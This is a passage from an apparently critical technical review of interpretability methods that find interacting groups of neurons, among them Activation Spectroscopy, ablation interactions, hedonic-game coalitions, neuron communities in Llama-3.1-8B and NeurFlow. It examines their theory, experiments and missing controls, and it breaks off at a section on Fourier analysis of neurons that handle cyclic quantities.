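In the example, the search can start with neuron 1 and add neuron 2, because neither column predicts the other. It then rejects neurons 3 and 4, whose columns equal $x_1x_2$, and neuron 5, whose column is constant. The branches without neuron 1 lead to {3} and {4} in the same way. This reduces the eight tied sets to three: {1, 2}, {3} and {4}.

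This is an improvement, but the three remaining sets still describe the same column, because the check removes padding within each set and doesn't compare the sets with each other. If the next layer takes input only from neuron 3, neurons 1, 2 and 4 have no effect on the output, yet the method still reports them. To find out which neurons the network uses, one would have to switch off neuron 3 and leave the others alone. That produces a pattern outside the table, which is the kind of evidence the first repair excludes.

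The check also favors neurons that are on about half the time. If a set passes it perfectly, the parity of every group of its members averages to 0 over the observed patterns. This is possible only if all on-off combinations of the members are equally common, so each neuron has to be on exactly half the time. A neuron that is on for 10% of inputs has an average of −0.8, which makes it a close match for a constant. The method's threshold for "close" allows some deviation, but the check still works against neurons that fire rarely. Such neurons are likely to represent rare features, and some of them are easy to label, like the earlier neuron for the word "blue".

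### Searching with only the observed patterns

Reing and colleagues argue that the guarantees of Goldreich–Levin carry over, because averaging over the observed patterns gives the same coefficients as averaging over all patterns, apart from a constant factor. This holds for a single coefficient, but the factor matters for the search as a whole. With 100 neurons and 60,000 patterns, the largest possible coefficient of a function with outputs ±1 is about $5 \times 10^{-26}$, so in practice one has to rescale by averaging over the observed patterns alone. Each of the eight tied coefficients in the five-neuron table then becomes 1, and their squares add up to 8. O'Donnell's limit on the number of surviving branches assumes that the squares add up to at most 1. With 100 neurons and 60,000 patterns, they could add up to about $2 \times 10^{25}$.

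Weighing the branches is an even bigger problem. In the lecture slides *Learning and Fourier Analysis*, Yaroslavtsev distinguishes between learning from random samples of a function and being able to ask for its output on any input. Goldreich–Levin needs to be able to choose its inputs, because it weighs a branch by comparing patterns that agree on every neuron it has not yet split on, and a fixed dataset rarely contains such pairs. After a split on neuron 1 in the table above, the search would need two rows that agree on neurons 2 to 5. There are none, so the two halves get exactly the same weight.

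The same thing happens in a wide layer. Suppose the observed patterns of 100 neurons all still differ on the last 40 neurons alone. After the search has split on the first 60, all $2^{60}$ branches (about $10^{18}$) have the same weight, so the search can't use the weights to choose which branches to keep. The redundancy check prunes some branches, but regardless of whether they affect the output.

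Reing and colleagues report a running time only a constant multiple of the original algorithm's, and their searches finished and returned sensible sets. Their software therefore probably weighs branches less strictly than the definition requires. A looser search can still be useful, but the theorem doesn't cover it, so trust in it has to rest on experiments.

### Tests on a function with a known answer

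The first experiments use a function of four variables from one of O'Donnell's lectures. Its output is +1 if variables 3 and 4 are both on. It is also +1 if the four values, read in order, never rise or never fall. Otherwise it is −1. Its coefficients come in three sizes:

| Size | Sets |
|---|---|
| 5/8 | {3, 4} |
| 3/8 | {1, 2}, {1, 4}, {2, 3} |
| 1/8 | the other twelve, including the empty set |

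The correct answer is each variable's influence, the sum of the squared coefficients of the sets that contain it. Variable 1 belongs to two sets at 3/8 and six at 1/8, so its influence is $(9 + 9 + 6)/64 = 24/64$. Variable 2 has the same influence. Variables 3 and 4 each belong to the set at 5/8, one at 3/8 and six at 1/8, so each has an influence of $(25 + 9 + 6)/64 = 40/64$.

Reing and colleagues built one network that computes this function exactly and trained another to compute it almost exactly. They then compared Activation Spectroscopy with eight attribution methods. Each method's scores give every variable a share of the total importance. The table below shows the total variation distance between those shares and the correct ones, which is half the sum of the absolute differences and ranges from 0 (a perfect match) to 1 (the worst possible). Saliency measures how sensitive the output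 is to tiny changes in a variable. Integrated gradients adds up these sensitivities along a path from a blank input to the real one, and feature ablation removes one variable at a time.

| Method | Exact network | Trained network | With a constant variable | With 96 noise variables, 1,000 samples | With 96 noise variables, 50 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation Spectroscopy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.042 | 0.188 |
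| Saliency | 0.079 | 0.040 | 0.166 | 0.246 | 0.250 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.156 | 0.051 | 0.389 | 0.377 | 0.467 |
| Feature ablation | 0.156 | 0.072 | 0.421 | 0.441 | 0.485 |
| Shapley values | 0.156 | 0.052 | 0.475 | too slow | too slow |

The new method scores best in every column. With just 50 samples per estimate, it reliably found only the largest coefficients, such as the one for {3, 4}, and its lead over saliency was small.

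The four largest coefficients alone don't give the exact influences, although Reing and colleagues report that they were enough for a perfect estimate. Those four give influences of 18/64, 18/64, 34/64 and 34/64, each 6/64 too low. After conversion to shares, the distance from the true values is about 0.03. Spreading the missing weight evenly over the remaining twelve sets reduces the distance to 0, because in this function that weight happens to be spread evenly. The same step would give wrong answers on a function with a less regular spectrum.

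A more serious problem is that the comparison judges methods by influence, which is a sum of squared Fourier coefficients, and Activation Spectroscopy is the only method in it that estimates Fourier coefficients. The others measure different quantities. The Shapley values of this function, going from all variables off to all on, are $\tfrac16$, $-\tfrac12$, $\tfrac16$ and $\tfrac16$, so variable 2 has the largest effect by that definition but one of the two smallest by influence. Both answers are correct under their own definitions. *Boolean PCSPs through the lens of Fourier Analysis* (2026) defines influence relative to a chosen distribution over inputs, and treats a form of the Shapley value as the influence under one particular distribution. Reing and colleagues use the uniform distribution instead. Of the other methods, saliency has the definition most similar to influence, and it also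 comes closest to Activation Spectroscopy in the results. To some extent, then, the table ranks the methods by how similar their definitions are to influence.

The exact network and the trained one have nearly the same outputs on all 16 patterns, so their Shapley values should also be nearly the same, but the distances are 0.156 and 0.052, respectively. A likely cause is Captum, the software library that supplied this and the other competing methods. By default, Captum removes a variable by setting it to 0, which is neither on nor off in this coding, and the two networks can behave quite differently at that value.

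The same default may explain the result of the test with the constant variable. Reing and colleagues gave a network a fifth input that was always 1, and every rival method attributed importance to it, often more than to any other variable. They call this a bias in attribution methods, since the variable carries no information about the output in the data. But the network may still depend on the variable. During training it could have learned to use the constant input as part of its bias term, in which case setting the input to 0 would change the output. Hidden layers can also contain neurons that are always on and that the network needs. Activation Spectroscopy filters out these neurons, although an ablation would reveal them.

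### Digits at the input and one layer in

The experiments on handwritten digits have no known answer to compare with. When the task grew from two digits to all ten, the pixels that Activation Spectroscopy selected moved from the 7's top bar to the digits' boundaries. The 100 highest-scoring pixels under saliency and integrated gradients hardly changed, which Reing and colleagues count against those older methods.

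It could equally mean that the methods measure different things. At the input layer, Activation Spectroscopy uses only the images and the network's outputs on them. Two classifiers with the same outputs on those images would get the same pixel sets, even if one were a list of memorised answers. The outputs of a classifier that is nearly always right closely follow the true labels, so the top bar of the 7 may show how 7s differ from 1s in the dataset, which one could learn without a network. A simple check would be to run the method on the labels instead of the logits and see whether the pixels change.

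In the middle layer, the on-off patterns at least depend on what the network has learned. Reing and colleagues varied dropout there, a training technique that switches off a random share of the neurons at each step so that the network can't rely too heavily on any one. With more dropout, the sets of neurons the method found became smaller, and more neurons were redundant with them. Their explanation is that the network has to pack the relevant information into fewer neurons and keep spare copies of it, because any neuron might be missing.

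Both trends are plausible, but they may be a single trend. When the method builds a set, it checks for redundant neurons and leaves them out. If dropout produces more copies of neurons, this check excludes more of them, and the sets shrink even if the network combines its neurons in the same way as it would without dropout. Running the search without the check, or adding copies of neurons to a network trained without dropout, would help separate the two effects.

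There may be another reason for the smaller sets. *On the Analysis of Boolean Functions and Fourier-Entropy-Influence Conjecture* (2023) gives a proof that the influences of a ±1-valued function's variables add up to the average size of its sets, weighted by their squared coefficients. For the four-variable function, both quantities are 2. A network trained with dropout has to give the right answer when random neurons are missing, so flipping a single neuron should change its output less often. This would lower the total influence, and therefore the average set size. The theorem applies to functions on all patterns, but something similar may hold on the observed ones. In that case, smaller sets would show that the network tolerates damage better, but not necessarily that its code is less distributed.

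### Emotions in a language model

The largest experiment used a version of RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, that other researchers had trained to label the emotion in short texts. Reing and colleagues searched the feed-forward block of layer 10 and found a small collection of sets of up to four neurons. A language model computes separate activations for each token, so they treated each sentence as one unit and applied any change to a neuron at every token in the sentence.

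They then intervened on the neurons in these sets, setting the output of each neuron that was active on a sentence to 0 and that of each inactive neuron to its average activation. On a random sample of 6,400 of the 43,410 training sentences, changing at least one of the sets changed the model's decision 32.4% of the time.

That result is hard to interpret because the paper describes no control with randomly chosen sets of the same sizes. It also counts every sentence on which at least one set changed the decision, so testing more sets can raise the total. If the method had found ten sets, and each changed the decision on 4% of sentences independently of the others, at least one would do so on about 34% of them. The model chooses among 28 labels, several of them close in meaning, so even a small disturbance could tip a decision from one to another. The result would be impressive if at least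 one of ten random sets changed the decision on only 5% of sentences, but at 30% the search would have found almost nothing special. This control would have taken little extra computation, since the interventions don't require a new search.

Changing a whole set of neurons and changing its neurons one at a time led to different decisions in only 0.96% of cases. The reason to look at sets is that neurons may have joint effects, and by this measure such effects were rare. But the measure is crude, because two interventions can change the logits very differently and still lead to the same label.

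Reing and colleagues illustrate the disagreement with the sentence about horror-film podcasts. Changing neuron 700 alone changed the emotion, but changing neurons 436, 700 and 744 together didn't, and neither did adding neuron 761 to those three. They regard this as preliminary evidence that the joint state of the neurons matters, but it could be explained just as well by adding up a fixed effect for each neuron. Suppose the winning label leads by 2.5 points, changing neuron 700 reduces the lead by 3, and changing neurons 436 and 744 increases it by 1 each. Changing neuron 700 alone then changes the decision, while changing all three reduces the lead by only 1 and doesn't. To show a joint effect, one would have to measure the logits and find that changing the neurons together has a different effect from the sum of their separate effects.

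It is also unclear whether these four units are neurons in the strict sense. Their index numbers are all below 768, the width of the residual stream in the base version of RoBERTa. Each feed-forward block in that model has 3,072 neurons, and four numbers drawn at random from 3,072 would all fall below 768 only about once in 256 tries. The units may therefore be coordinates of the block's output, which has no privileged basis. If so, "on" and "off" only record which side of an arbitrary axis the output falls on.

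### What on and off leave out

Reducing each activation to its sign discards its size, which Reing and colleagues acknowledge could lose a lot of information. But they report that in every experiment, each on-off pattern corresponded to a single vector of exact activations, so in principle one could recover the vector from the pattern.

In a wide layer, unique patterns are almost bound to occur. If 60,000 images were spread evenly over the patterns of 40 neurons, the chance that even one pair shared a pattern would be less than 1 in 500. He, Lei and colleagues (2021) found in *Neural networks behave as hash encoders* that almost every real example had its own pattern in sufficiently wide networks. This was already true of an untrained network on handwritten digits, so unique patterns aren't evidence that the patterns preserve anything the network has learned.

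In one test, He and colleagues trained small networks with five hidden layers on photographs and looked at each layer separately. In the first layer, nearly every image had its own pattern, but the patterns were relatively poor at predicting an image's class. In later layers, more images shared a pattern, yet the patterns predicted the class better.

Their other results are more favourable to Activation Spectroscopy. For five image networks trained on handwritten digits, giving each new image the label of the images with the most similar on-off patterns was right 98.6 to 99.5% of the time. The on-off states therefore keep most of the information needed to tell digits apart, so they are a reasonable place to start, at least for simple classifiers.

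Evidence from language models suggests that the size of an activation also matters. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* examined units in a small Llama model on news stories. In one unit, activations near the middle of its range for science and technology occurred on stories about computer chips. Higher activations occurred on technology stories that were partly about business, such as subscription plans for wireless internet, and lower ones on stories that mixed in sport or world news. If all these activations are positive, they all count as "on".

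*Neurons Speak in Ranges* also tested whether the model depends on these ranges. For each topic, the researchers zeroed the most active units either completely or only when their activation fell within the range typical of that topic. In GPT-2, on encyclopedia articles in 14 categories, both interventions lowered accuracy on the target category by about 80 percentage points. Complete zeroing also lowered accuracy on the other categories by about 15 points, compared with only 1.5 for zeroing within the range. In Llama, on the same articles, accuracy on the other categories fell by 91 points with complete zeroing and 66 with zeroing within the range, so restricting the zeroing prevented a smaller share of the damage. Some of the advantage is expected because zeroing within a range changes fewer activations, so a fairer comparison would zero the same number of activations in randomly chosen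 ranges. The results still suggest that different sizes of activation can carry different information, which Activation Spectroscopy can't detect.

RoBERTa is also difficult because its neurons use GELU, a smooth activation function with no sharp boundary between on and off. In a discussion of the polytope lens, an earlier approach based on on-off patterns, Sharkey noted that functions like GELU require codes with values between 0 and 1. Recording several levels for each neuron would lose less information, but there would be far more patterns to search.

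### From an important set to a meaning

For a hidden layer, the method outputs a list of sets of neurons, such as {436, 700, 744}, with a coefficient for each set. A large coefficient means that the logit tends to be high when an even number of those neurons are off and low when an odd number are, or the reverse. The coefficient measures the set's importance in the observed data. It doesn't show what the neurons respond to, and a person could rarely connect "an even number of these are off" with anything in a sentence or an image.

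The method would also struggle with the eight-bit letter code that Reing and colleagues use to explain distributed representations. Recognising an "i" takes all eight bits, so the task resembles the ten-neuron AND of the previous section, whose coefficients are too small for a search to detect. The method finds sets whose parity matters, whereas in a code like ASCII the meaning depends on the whole pattern.

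A researcher could try to interpret a set of neurons by hand, sorting the inputs by the neurons' joint state and looking at what the inputs in each group have in common. The discussion of *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* includes a similar idea, that pictures of sunny days might share the on-off state of some subset of neurons, and that flipping that subset might make another picture "more sunny". According to the reply, this was a major research question that needed an answer before the approach could be really useful. Activation Spectroscopy could help by proposing which subsets to examine. Reing and colleagues report set sizes, redundancy and changed decisions for the hidden layers they studied, but they don't attach a meaning to any set.

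Activation Spectroscopy has had little direct follow-up. *Differentiable Logic Synthesis* (Pavlov, 2026) describes it as the first direct application of Goldreich–Levin to neural networks, but doesn't test it and is about training networks to compute exact logical functions. The work on SPEX and ProxySPEX has taken the same mathematics further, mostly on words and attention heads. Its main test uses the recovered coefficients to predict the output on new patterns, and would suit hidden neurons too. A high score alone would show only that the sets matter, but together with a comparison against random sets, it would show whether they are worth trying to interpret.

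## Groups of neurons identified by removing them together

Activation Spectroscopy searches a table of recorded activations for important sets of neurons. A more direct approach is to remove several neurons at once and compare the damage with that from removing each one alone.

### Cooperation and backup

Let $f$ be a network's output with neurons $i$ and $j$ both present, $f_{-i}$ and $f_{-j}$ its output without one of them, and $f_{-ij}$ its output without either. The interaction of the two neurons is

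$$I_{ij} = f - f_{-i} - f_{-j} + f_{-ij}.$$

| The output is | Both present | Without $i$ | Without $j$ | Without both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if both are present (AND) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| 1 if at least one is present (OR) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| the number of neurons present | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The interaction between two neurons is positive when the output depends on having both, and negative when each can compensate for the removal of the other.

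Two neurons are backups for each other if removing both does more damage than the sum of the damage from removing each alone. For example, if the output is the OR of two active neurons, removing either one changes nothing, but removing both lowers the output by 1. If the output is their AND, removing either one lowers it by 1 and removing both also lowers it by 1, so the joint damage is less than the sum.

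Backups can also make the results of removing units one at a time misleading. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looks for backups among GPT-2's attention heads by removing heads together. Its ranking scored 0.94 to 0.97, depending on the replacement value, compared with 0.60 to 0.75 for a ranking based on single removals. Not all interactions are this informative. *Perturbation Probing* (2026) measured 184 pairs among the 30 most important neurons of one small language model and 43 pairs among the top 20 of another. The interactions were noisy, and their sum correlated only weakly (0.20 and 0.18) with what the single-neuron effects left unexplained.

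The interaction between two neurons also depends on which other neurons are present. Suppose the output is 1 if at least two of three neurons are present, and 0 otherwise. When the third is present, either of the first two is enough to give 1, so their interaction is −1. Without the third, both are needed, so their interaction is +1. Removing pairs from an otherwise intact network measures only the first case.

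Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks*, measured how strongly parts of an input, such as image patches, interact when different numbers of the other parts are present. They found strong interactions when very few or nearly all of the other parts were present, and weak ones in between. They attribute the weakness to the larger number of possible combinations when an intermediate number of parts are present, which makes the training signal inconsistent. Some of the weakness may also come from averaging, since positive and negative interactions in different combinations cancel.

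### Coalitions in ranking models

*Hedonic Neurons* (Chowdhury, Nijasure and colleagues, 2025) uses scores for pairs of neurons to divide a whole layer into groups. The researchers finetuned three language models (LLaMA-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B) on pairs of a search query and a text passage, for three tasks: predicting the share of the query's words that occur in the passage (query-term coverage), predicting how often those words occur relative to the passage's length, and ranking passages by relevance. Finetuning changed only the feed-forward blocks of layers 7 to 14, so they looked for groups there.

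The method works as follows:

1. Score every pair of neurons in a layer. One version uses the ablation interaction. The other needs no ablation and gives high scores to neurons that are active together but have output vectors pointing in different directions.
2. Rate any group, from the point of view of one member, by that neuron's average score with its three best partners in the group.
3. Sample many candidate groups of 2 to 10 neurons. For each neuron, find the sampled group it rates highest and list its three best partners there.
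4. Find a set of neurons that are linked through their lists and whose lists name nobody outside the set. Make this set a coalition, remove it and repeat with the remaining neurons.

Economists call this kind of problem a hedonic game, because each player cares only about who else is in its group. Here the players are neurons, and their preferences are scores. The goal is a stable division, in which no set of neurons could form a new group that gives every one of them a higher score than its current group. Suppose neurons A and B have a score of 0.9, C and D have 0.8, A and C have 0.5, and all other pairs have 0. If each neuron's score for a group is its score with its best partner there, the division {A, B} and {C, D} is stable, but {A, C} and {B, D} is not, because A and B would both score higher together.

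No one can check every possible group, so the method relies on a theorem about samples. With the settings Chowdhury and colleagues chose, there should be a 90% chance that at most 10% of groups drawn in the same way would upset the division. But the number of samples required grows with the square of the number of neurons. For the 14,336 neurons in a layer of LLaMA-3.1-8B, the formula gives about 24 billion per round, before an unspecified constant factor. Chowdhury and colleagues drew 800,000 and kept 80,000. If the groups they kept had six members on average, each neuron would appear in about 33 of them, alongside fewer than 170 other neurons. The sampling favours high-scoring groups, which helps, but the theorem gives little reason to trust the result, so the support for it has to come from the experiments.

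| Groups | Damage from removal, query-term coverage | Alignment with a known ranking signal | Predicting the target from the groups ($R^2$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, same sizes | 0.00–0.01 | 0.04–0.07 | 0.08–0.12 |
| Two clustering methods | 0.02–0.03 | 0.10–0.18 | 0.15–0.21 |
| Coalitions, scores without ablation | 0.07–0.09 | 0.38–0.49 | 0.33–0.38 |
| Coalitions, ablation scores | 0.11–0.14 | 0.55–0.67 | 0.42–0.47 |

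Here, removing a coalition means resetting its neurons' weights to their values before finetuning, and the damage is the resulting increase in the model's mean squared error. Alignment is the squared correlation between a coalition's average activation and the signal that best matches it from a standard list in search research.

The coalitions are clearly different from random groups of the same sizes, but it is hard to say how important they are. Coverage lies between 0 and 1, so someone who always guessed 0.5 would have an error of at most 0.25. An appendix gives the finetuned models' errors as 0.05 for Pythia, 0.52 for LLaMA and 10.94 for Mistral. Damage of 0.14 would nearly quadruple Pythia's error, while damage of 0.13 would raise Mistral's by about 1%. (The appendix describes 0.3 passes through the training data and the main text describes three, so the models in the experiments may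 have been better than this.)

Chowdhury and colleagues also followed coalitions from one layer to the next, using the weights that connect them. Typically 60 to 75% vanished at each step, meaning that they had no strong connection to the coalition they were matched with in the next layer. The researchers conclude that deeper layers mostly filter features rather than combine them. However, they report no such figures for random groups of neurons. With around 500 coalitions in a layer, almost any group would spread its output thinly over the next layer's coalitions and so count as vanished. The researchers acknowledge that later layers can also read a coalition's output directly from the residual stream. Their printed formula is not quite right, because it omits the weights through which a neuron writes to the residual stream.

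### Which sign means synergy?

Chowdhury and colleagues say that their coalitions have high synergy, meaning that the neurons produce something together that none could produce alone. That describes AND. But the score they use to form coalitions is

$$\phi_{ij} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[f_{-ij} - f_{-i} - f_{-j} + f\right],$$

which is the average interaction with its sign reversed. It gives −1 for AND and +1 for OR, so a method that looks for high scores would collect backups.

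To evaluate the finished coalitions, the appendix uses the same expression without the minus sign, which correctly gives AND +1. The accompanying text, though, interprets a positive value as removing both neurons doing more harm than the two separate removals combined, which is true of OR. (*A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (2026) uses "synergy" in yet another sense, taken from information theory, to rank attention heads.)

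If the researchers had used both formulas as printed, coalitions that scored high on the first should have scored poorly on the second. They report the opposite, with coalitions averaging 0.09 to 0.16 per pair, random groups about 0, and clusters −0.23 to −0.08. At least one formula probably differs from what the software computed, because the difference in how neurons are removed (resetting weights in one formula, zeroing activations in the other) seems unlikely to reverse the result.

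The sign may not even be the main problem. Both formulas use a logit taken immediately after the layer, by applying the model's final scoring weights $w$ to the residual stream $r$. Each neuron in the layer adds its activation $a_k$ times its output vector $v_k$, so this logit is

$$f = b + w \cdot r + \sum_k a_k\,(w \cdot v_k).$$

Removing a neuron changes only its own term in the sum. The effect of removing two neurons from the same layer therefore equals the sum of their separate effects, and their interaction is exactly 0 under either sign convention. Since the reported interactions aren't 0, Chowdhury and colleagues must have computed something else. For example, normalising the vector before applying the scoring weights could produce interactions, but these would come from rescaling the whole vector rather than from cooperation between particular neurons.

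The measurements of damage and alignment don't depend on these formulas being right, but they also don't show that the neurons cooperate, because removing a whole group of backups should do a lot of damage too. Removing the neurons one at a time would help to distinguish the two cases, since each removal should do serious damage in a cooperating group and almost none in a group of backups.

### Six neurons for the word after "an"

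A Goodfire paper from November 2026, *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, includes that kind of test. Shilov, Fel and colleagues ran Llama-3.1-8B on ten million prompts. For each prompt, they used each neuron's activation and the prediction's sensitivity to it to estimate which five neurons in each layer mattered most for the predicted next token. They then linked neurons that appeared together on these top-five lists much more often than expected by chance, and split the resulting network into communities.

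The researchers tested each community on new prompts. Removing it had to change the model's predictions substantially, and keeping it had to preserve them even when the researchers zeroed nearly all the other neurons in the same layers. They always kept a few neurons that matter for a large share of prompts. They measured changes in the predictions with the KL divergence, which is 0 if the probabilities of the next token stay the same and grows as they diverge.

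One community has six neurons, each in a different layer, that promote words starting with a vowel after "an". Shilov and colleagues sampled 8,000 prompts ending in "an", whether or not the community had passed its tests on them. Removing the six neurons gave a median divergence of 4.99, while removing six random neurons usually changed almost nothing. The median was 0.053 when they removed all of the 86,016 neurons in those layers except the six and four of the neurons that are always kept.

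They also tried all 64 subsets of the six on 100 prompts where the community had passed, with the other neurons in those layers still removed:

| Members still present | Mean divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06–0.07 |
| All but those in layers 5 and 14 | 0.65 |
| All but those in layers 5, 12 and 14 | 2.20 |
| Only those in layers 5 and 14 | 0.07 |
| Only those in layers 5 and 12 | about 0.2 |
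| Only the one in layer 14 | 0.68 |
| None | 4.56 |

Removing these neurons one at a time would suggest that none of them matters. With minus the divergence as the output, the neurons in layers 5 and 14 have an interaction of about −0.6 when the other four are present, so they back each other up. Shilov and colleagues call this redundant voting. Other communities are less redundant. In one that copies names from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

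Communities of at most 128 neurons passed the tests for at least one layer on 10.3% of new prompts, and for at least twelve layers on 3.3%. The attention heads and the remaining layers keep working normally during the tests, so passing doesn't mean that the communities fully explain a prediction. In a smaller run, Shilov and colleagues shuffled neurons between communities within each layer, keeping the communities' sizes the same. The shuffled groups passed on 2.9% of prompts, compared with 9.9% for the real ones. So the groupings matter, but some of the passes probably come from individual neurons that would make almost any group pass.

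### Suppressing neurons by changing the input

Setting a neuron to zero can put a network into a state that no input would produce. Suppose that neuron C outputs the sum of neurons A and B for all the inputs under study. If A is 2 and B is 1, setting C to 0 without changing A and B creates a combination that none of those inputs would produce.

Bleher avoids this by changing the input instead. At each step, the method finds the smallest change to the input that lowers the chosen neurons' activations at equal rates, continuing until all of them are off. The network can reach every state along the way. In the example, suppressing C also lowers A and B.

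The method draws an arrow from one neuron to another if suppressing the first changes the second. It adds a triangle if suppressing two neurons together changes a third, and larger groups work in the same way. Mathematicians call these building blocks simplices and the whole collection a directed simplicial complex. Before adding a simplex, Bleher suppresses the group on 128 inputs and tests whether the last neuron's activation typically changes by more than 1% of its normal variation, with a strict correction for the number of tests. The method tests a group only if all its smaller parts are already in the complex.

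The arrows show which activations change together as the input varies. This is useful to know, but it is closer to correlation than to cause and effect, so an arrow is not evidence that one neuron drives another. For example, because suppressing C lowers A and B, the complex contains arrows from C to A and B even if C is in a later layer and has no connection to them.

Bleher tried the method on networks with seven or eight hidden neurons that sort points in a plane into its four quadrants. He designed some by hand, trained others to over 99% accuracy, and left others with random weights. The complexes of the handcrafted networks had at most 23 simplices, including single neurons, and no simplex linked more than three neurons. The complexes of the trained networks had up to 365 simplices, which linked up to five neurons each.

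Bleher concludes that the size of a complex doesn't show that a structure was learned, because untrained networks also produced large complexes. These had up to 419 simplices, and some also linked five neurons. For one of the two architectures, five of the twelve untrained complexes were larger than the trained network's complex for the same quadrant. The counts are also inflated, because the same four suppressed neurons can appear in up to 24 different orders with the same target.

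The test also doesn't compare a group's effect with its members' effects, so a triangle is not evidence of an interaction. The method misses the most obvious joint computation in the handcrafted network, where one neuron detects $x > 0$, another detects $y > 0$, and a third combines them to recognise the upper-right quadrant. Suppressing the $x$ neuron moves the input sideways and leaves $y$ unchanged, so there is no arrow between the $x$ and $y$ neurons, and the method never tests the triangle.

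Zero ablation would miss this AND as well. At $x = y = 2$, the two detectors each output 2 and the quadrant neuron outputs their sum, 4. Zeroing either detector leaves 2 and zeroing both leaves 0, so the interaction is $4 - 2 - 2 + 0 = 0$. The AND comes from two other neurons, which detect negative $x$ and negative $y$ and inhibit the quadrant neuron. If one instead changes $x$, $y$, or both to −2, the quadrant neuron outputs 0 in each case, so the interaction is $4 - 0 - 0 + 0 = 4$. The same computation can therefore look purely additive or strongly cooperative, depending on whether one zeroes the detectors or changes the inputs.

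### Overlap, group size and replacement values

A polysemantic neuron should be able to belong to several groups. Chowdhury and colleagues don't allow this, since they assign each neuron in a layer to exactly one coalition. Shilov and colleagues split the neurons six times, from coarse to fine, so a neuron can belong to up to six communities, but only one per split.

In *NeurFlow*, Cao, Hoang and colleagues (2025) allow a neuron to belong to more than one group within a single analysis of an image classifier. They start from the output for one class and find the neurons, usually 16, in the layer below that seem to matter most to it. They repeat this for each of those neurons, working backwards through the network. For each neuron, they take the 50 image patches that activate it most and sort them into clusters of similar patches. They then group neurons that have similar clusters, so a neuron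 that responds to both petals and bees can be in one group for petals and another for bees.

In GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), masking the selected neurons in one late layer reduced accuracy to nearly 0, while masking the same number of random neurons had little effect. This is good evidence that the method selects important neurons, but it doesn't test the grouping. One could test the grouping by regrouping the same neurons at random and checking whether the groups' effects become less specific.

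Cao and colleagues came closer to such a test with a different classifier, ResNet50. They examined images that it wrongly labelled "bee" and found one group of neurons for pink petals and another for green backgrounds. Masking these groups stopped the network from labelling the images "bee", while masking random neurons barely changed its probabilities. When they masked a group, the images whose "bee" score fell most contained the feature matching that group.

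| Method | Can groups overlap? | Group size | How neurons are removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chowdhury and colleagues | No | 2 to over 150, in one layer | Weights from before finetuning, or zero |
| Shilov and colleagues | Only across splits | Up to 128, across layers | Zero |
| Bleher | Yes | Up to 5 in the tested networks | Input changed until they are off |
| Cao and colleagues | Yes | Usually from 16 candidates per neuron explained | Masked |

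Zeroing an attention head removes both its average contribution and its variation around that average, as *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) points out, while mean ablation removes only the variation. The same is true of neurons. Resetting a neuron's weights to their values from before finetuning removes only what finetuning changed, so a neuron that was already essential could appear not to matter.

The choice of replacement value often has little effect on how important a group of neurons appears. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), the accuracy lost by removing groups of neurons under zero ablation correlated at 0.80 to 0.98 with the loss under mean ablation. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) found that removing the neurons most important for one kind of task hurt that kind more than others, whether the replacement was zero, the average or the neuron's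 value on another input. But zero ablation and resampling disagreed completely in the earlier experiment on groups of neurons, so one can't assume that the choice won't matter.

Interactions seem to be more sensitive to the choice of ablation. *Mechanistic Tomography* (2026) measured interactions between groups of attention heads under both mean and zero ablation. The difference between two of the pairwise interactions was 0.75 under mean ablation and 0.41 under zero ablation, while a three-way interaction rose from 0.32 to 0.60. None of these values changed sign, but the size of an interaction means little unless we know what replaced the removed units.

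### Where a group's meaning comes from

In sparse probing, an older method, a researcher first chooses a feature, such as whether a text is in French, and then trains a simple classifier to detect it from the activations of only a few neurons. The group therefore doesn't need to be named afterwards. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, used such classifiers on language models and found that early layers were highly polysemantic, while neurons in deeper layers were more specialised. But the method finds only features that someone thought to look for, and the network may not use the information that the classifier relies on.

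Methods that find a group of neurons first must then interpret it separately. Cao and colleagues showed GPT-4o the image patches that activate a group and asked what they have in common, so their labels describe inputs. Shilov and colleagues gave a newer language model the prompts on which a community passed its tests, along with the predictions before and after its removal, so their labels mainly describe what the community does. According to these labels, 42% of the communities complete common phrases such as "each other", and only about 4% retrieve or compute something. Shilov and colleagues warn that labels may be inaccurate or too broad.

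Chowdhury and colleagues instead match coalitions to known ranking signals, so no one has to interpret examples. However, these signals include query-term coverage, which some of the models had learned to output. In those models, any neurons that carry the output will match that signal, even if they compute no recognisable intermediate step.

Each of these labels could also describe the individual neurons in its group. The six neurons that promote vowel words can largely replace one another, so each may do roughly the same job. In that case, the group is a useful list of neurons to remove together, but it has no meaning beyond that of its individual neurons.

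A distributed code would produce different interactions. In the eight-bit code for letters, suppose the output is 1 when the pattern represents "i" and 0 otherwise. Every pair of the four bits that are on then has an interaction of +1. Showing that a hidden layer contains such a group would require strong positive interactions, measured with a sensible replacement value, and a label that fits the whole group but none of its individual neurons.

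## Fourier analysis of neurons that handle cyclic quantities

Weekdays, clock times and remainders lie on a cycle, so a researcher can plot a neuron's activation against the position on that cycle. Fourier analysis splits the resulting curve into sine waves of different frequencies. Each neuron has its own spectrum, whose coefficients describe how its activation depends on a single number, the position on the cycle, whereas the Fourier coefficients in earlier sections described how an output depends on sets of on-off neurons.

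On a cycle with an odd number of steps $p$, any activation pattern $h(a)$ is a sum of waves:

$$h(a) = m + \sum_{k=1}^{(p-1)/2} A_k \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k a}{p} + \varphi_k\right).$$

Here $m$ is the neuron's average activation, and the frequency $k$ is the number of complete waves in one trip around the cycle. $A_k$ is the height of the wave with frequency $k$, and the phase $\varphi_k$ sets where its peaks fall. Frequency $k$ accounts for a share $A_k^2/\sum_j A_j^2$ of the neuron's variance. If one share is close to 1, a single frequency and phase describe the neuron's response to every input.

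### A neuron that looks patternless

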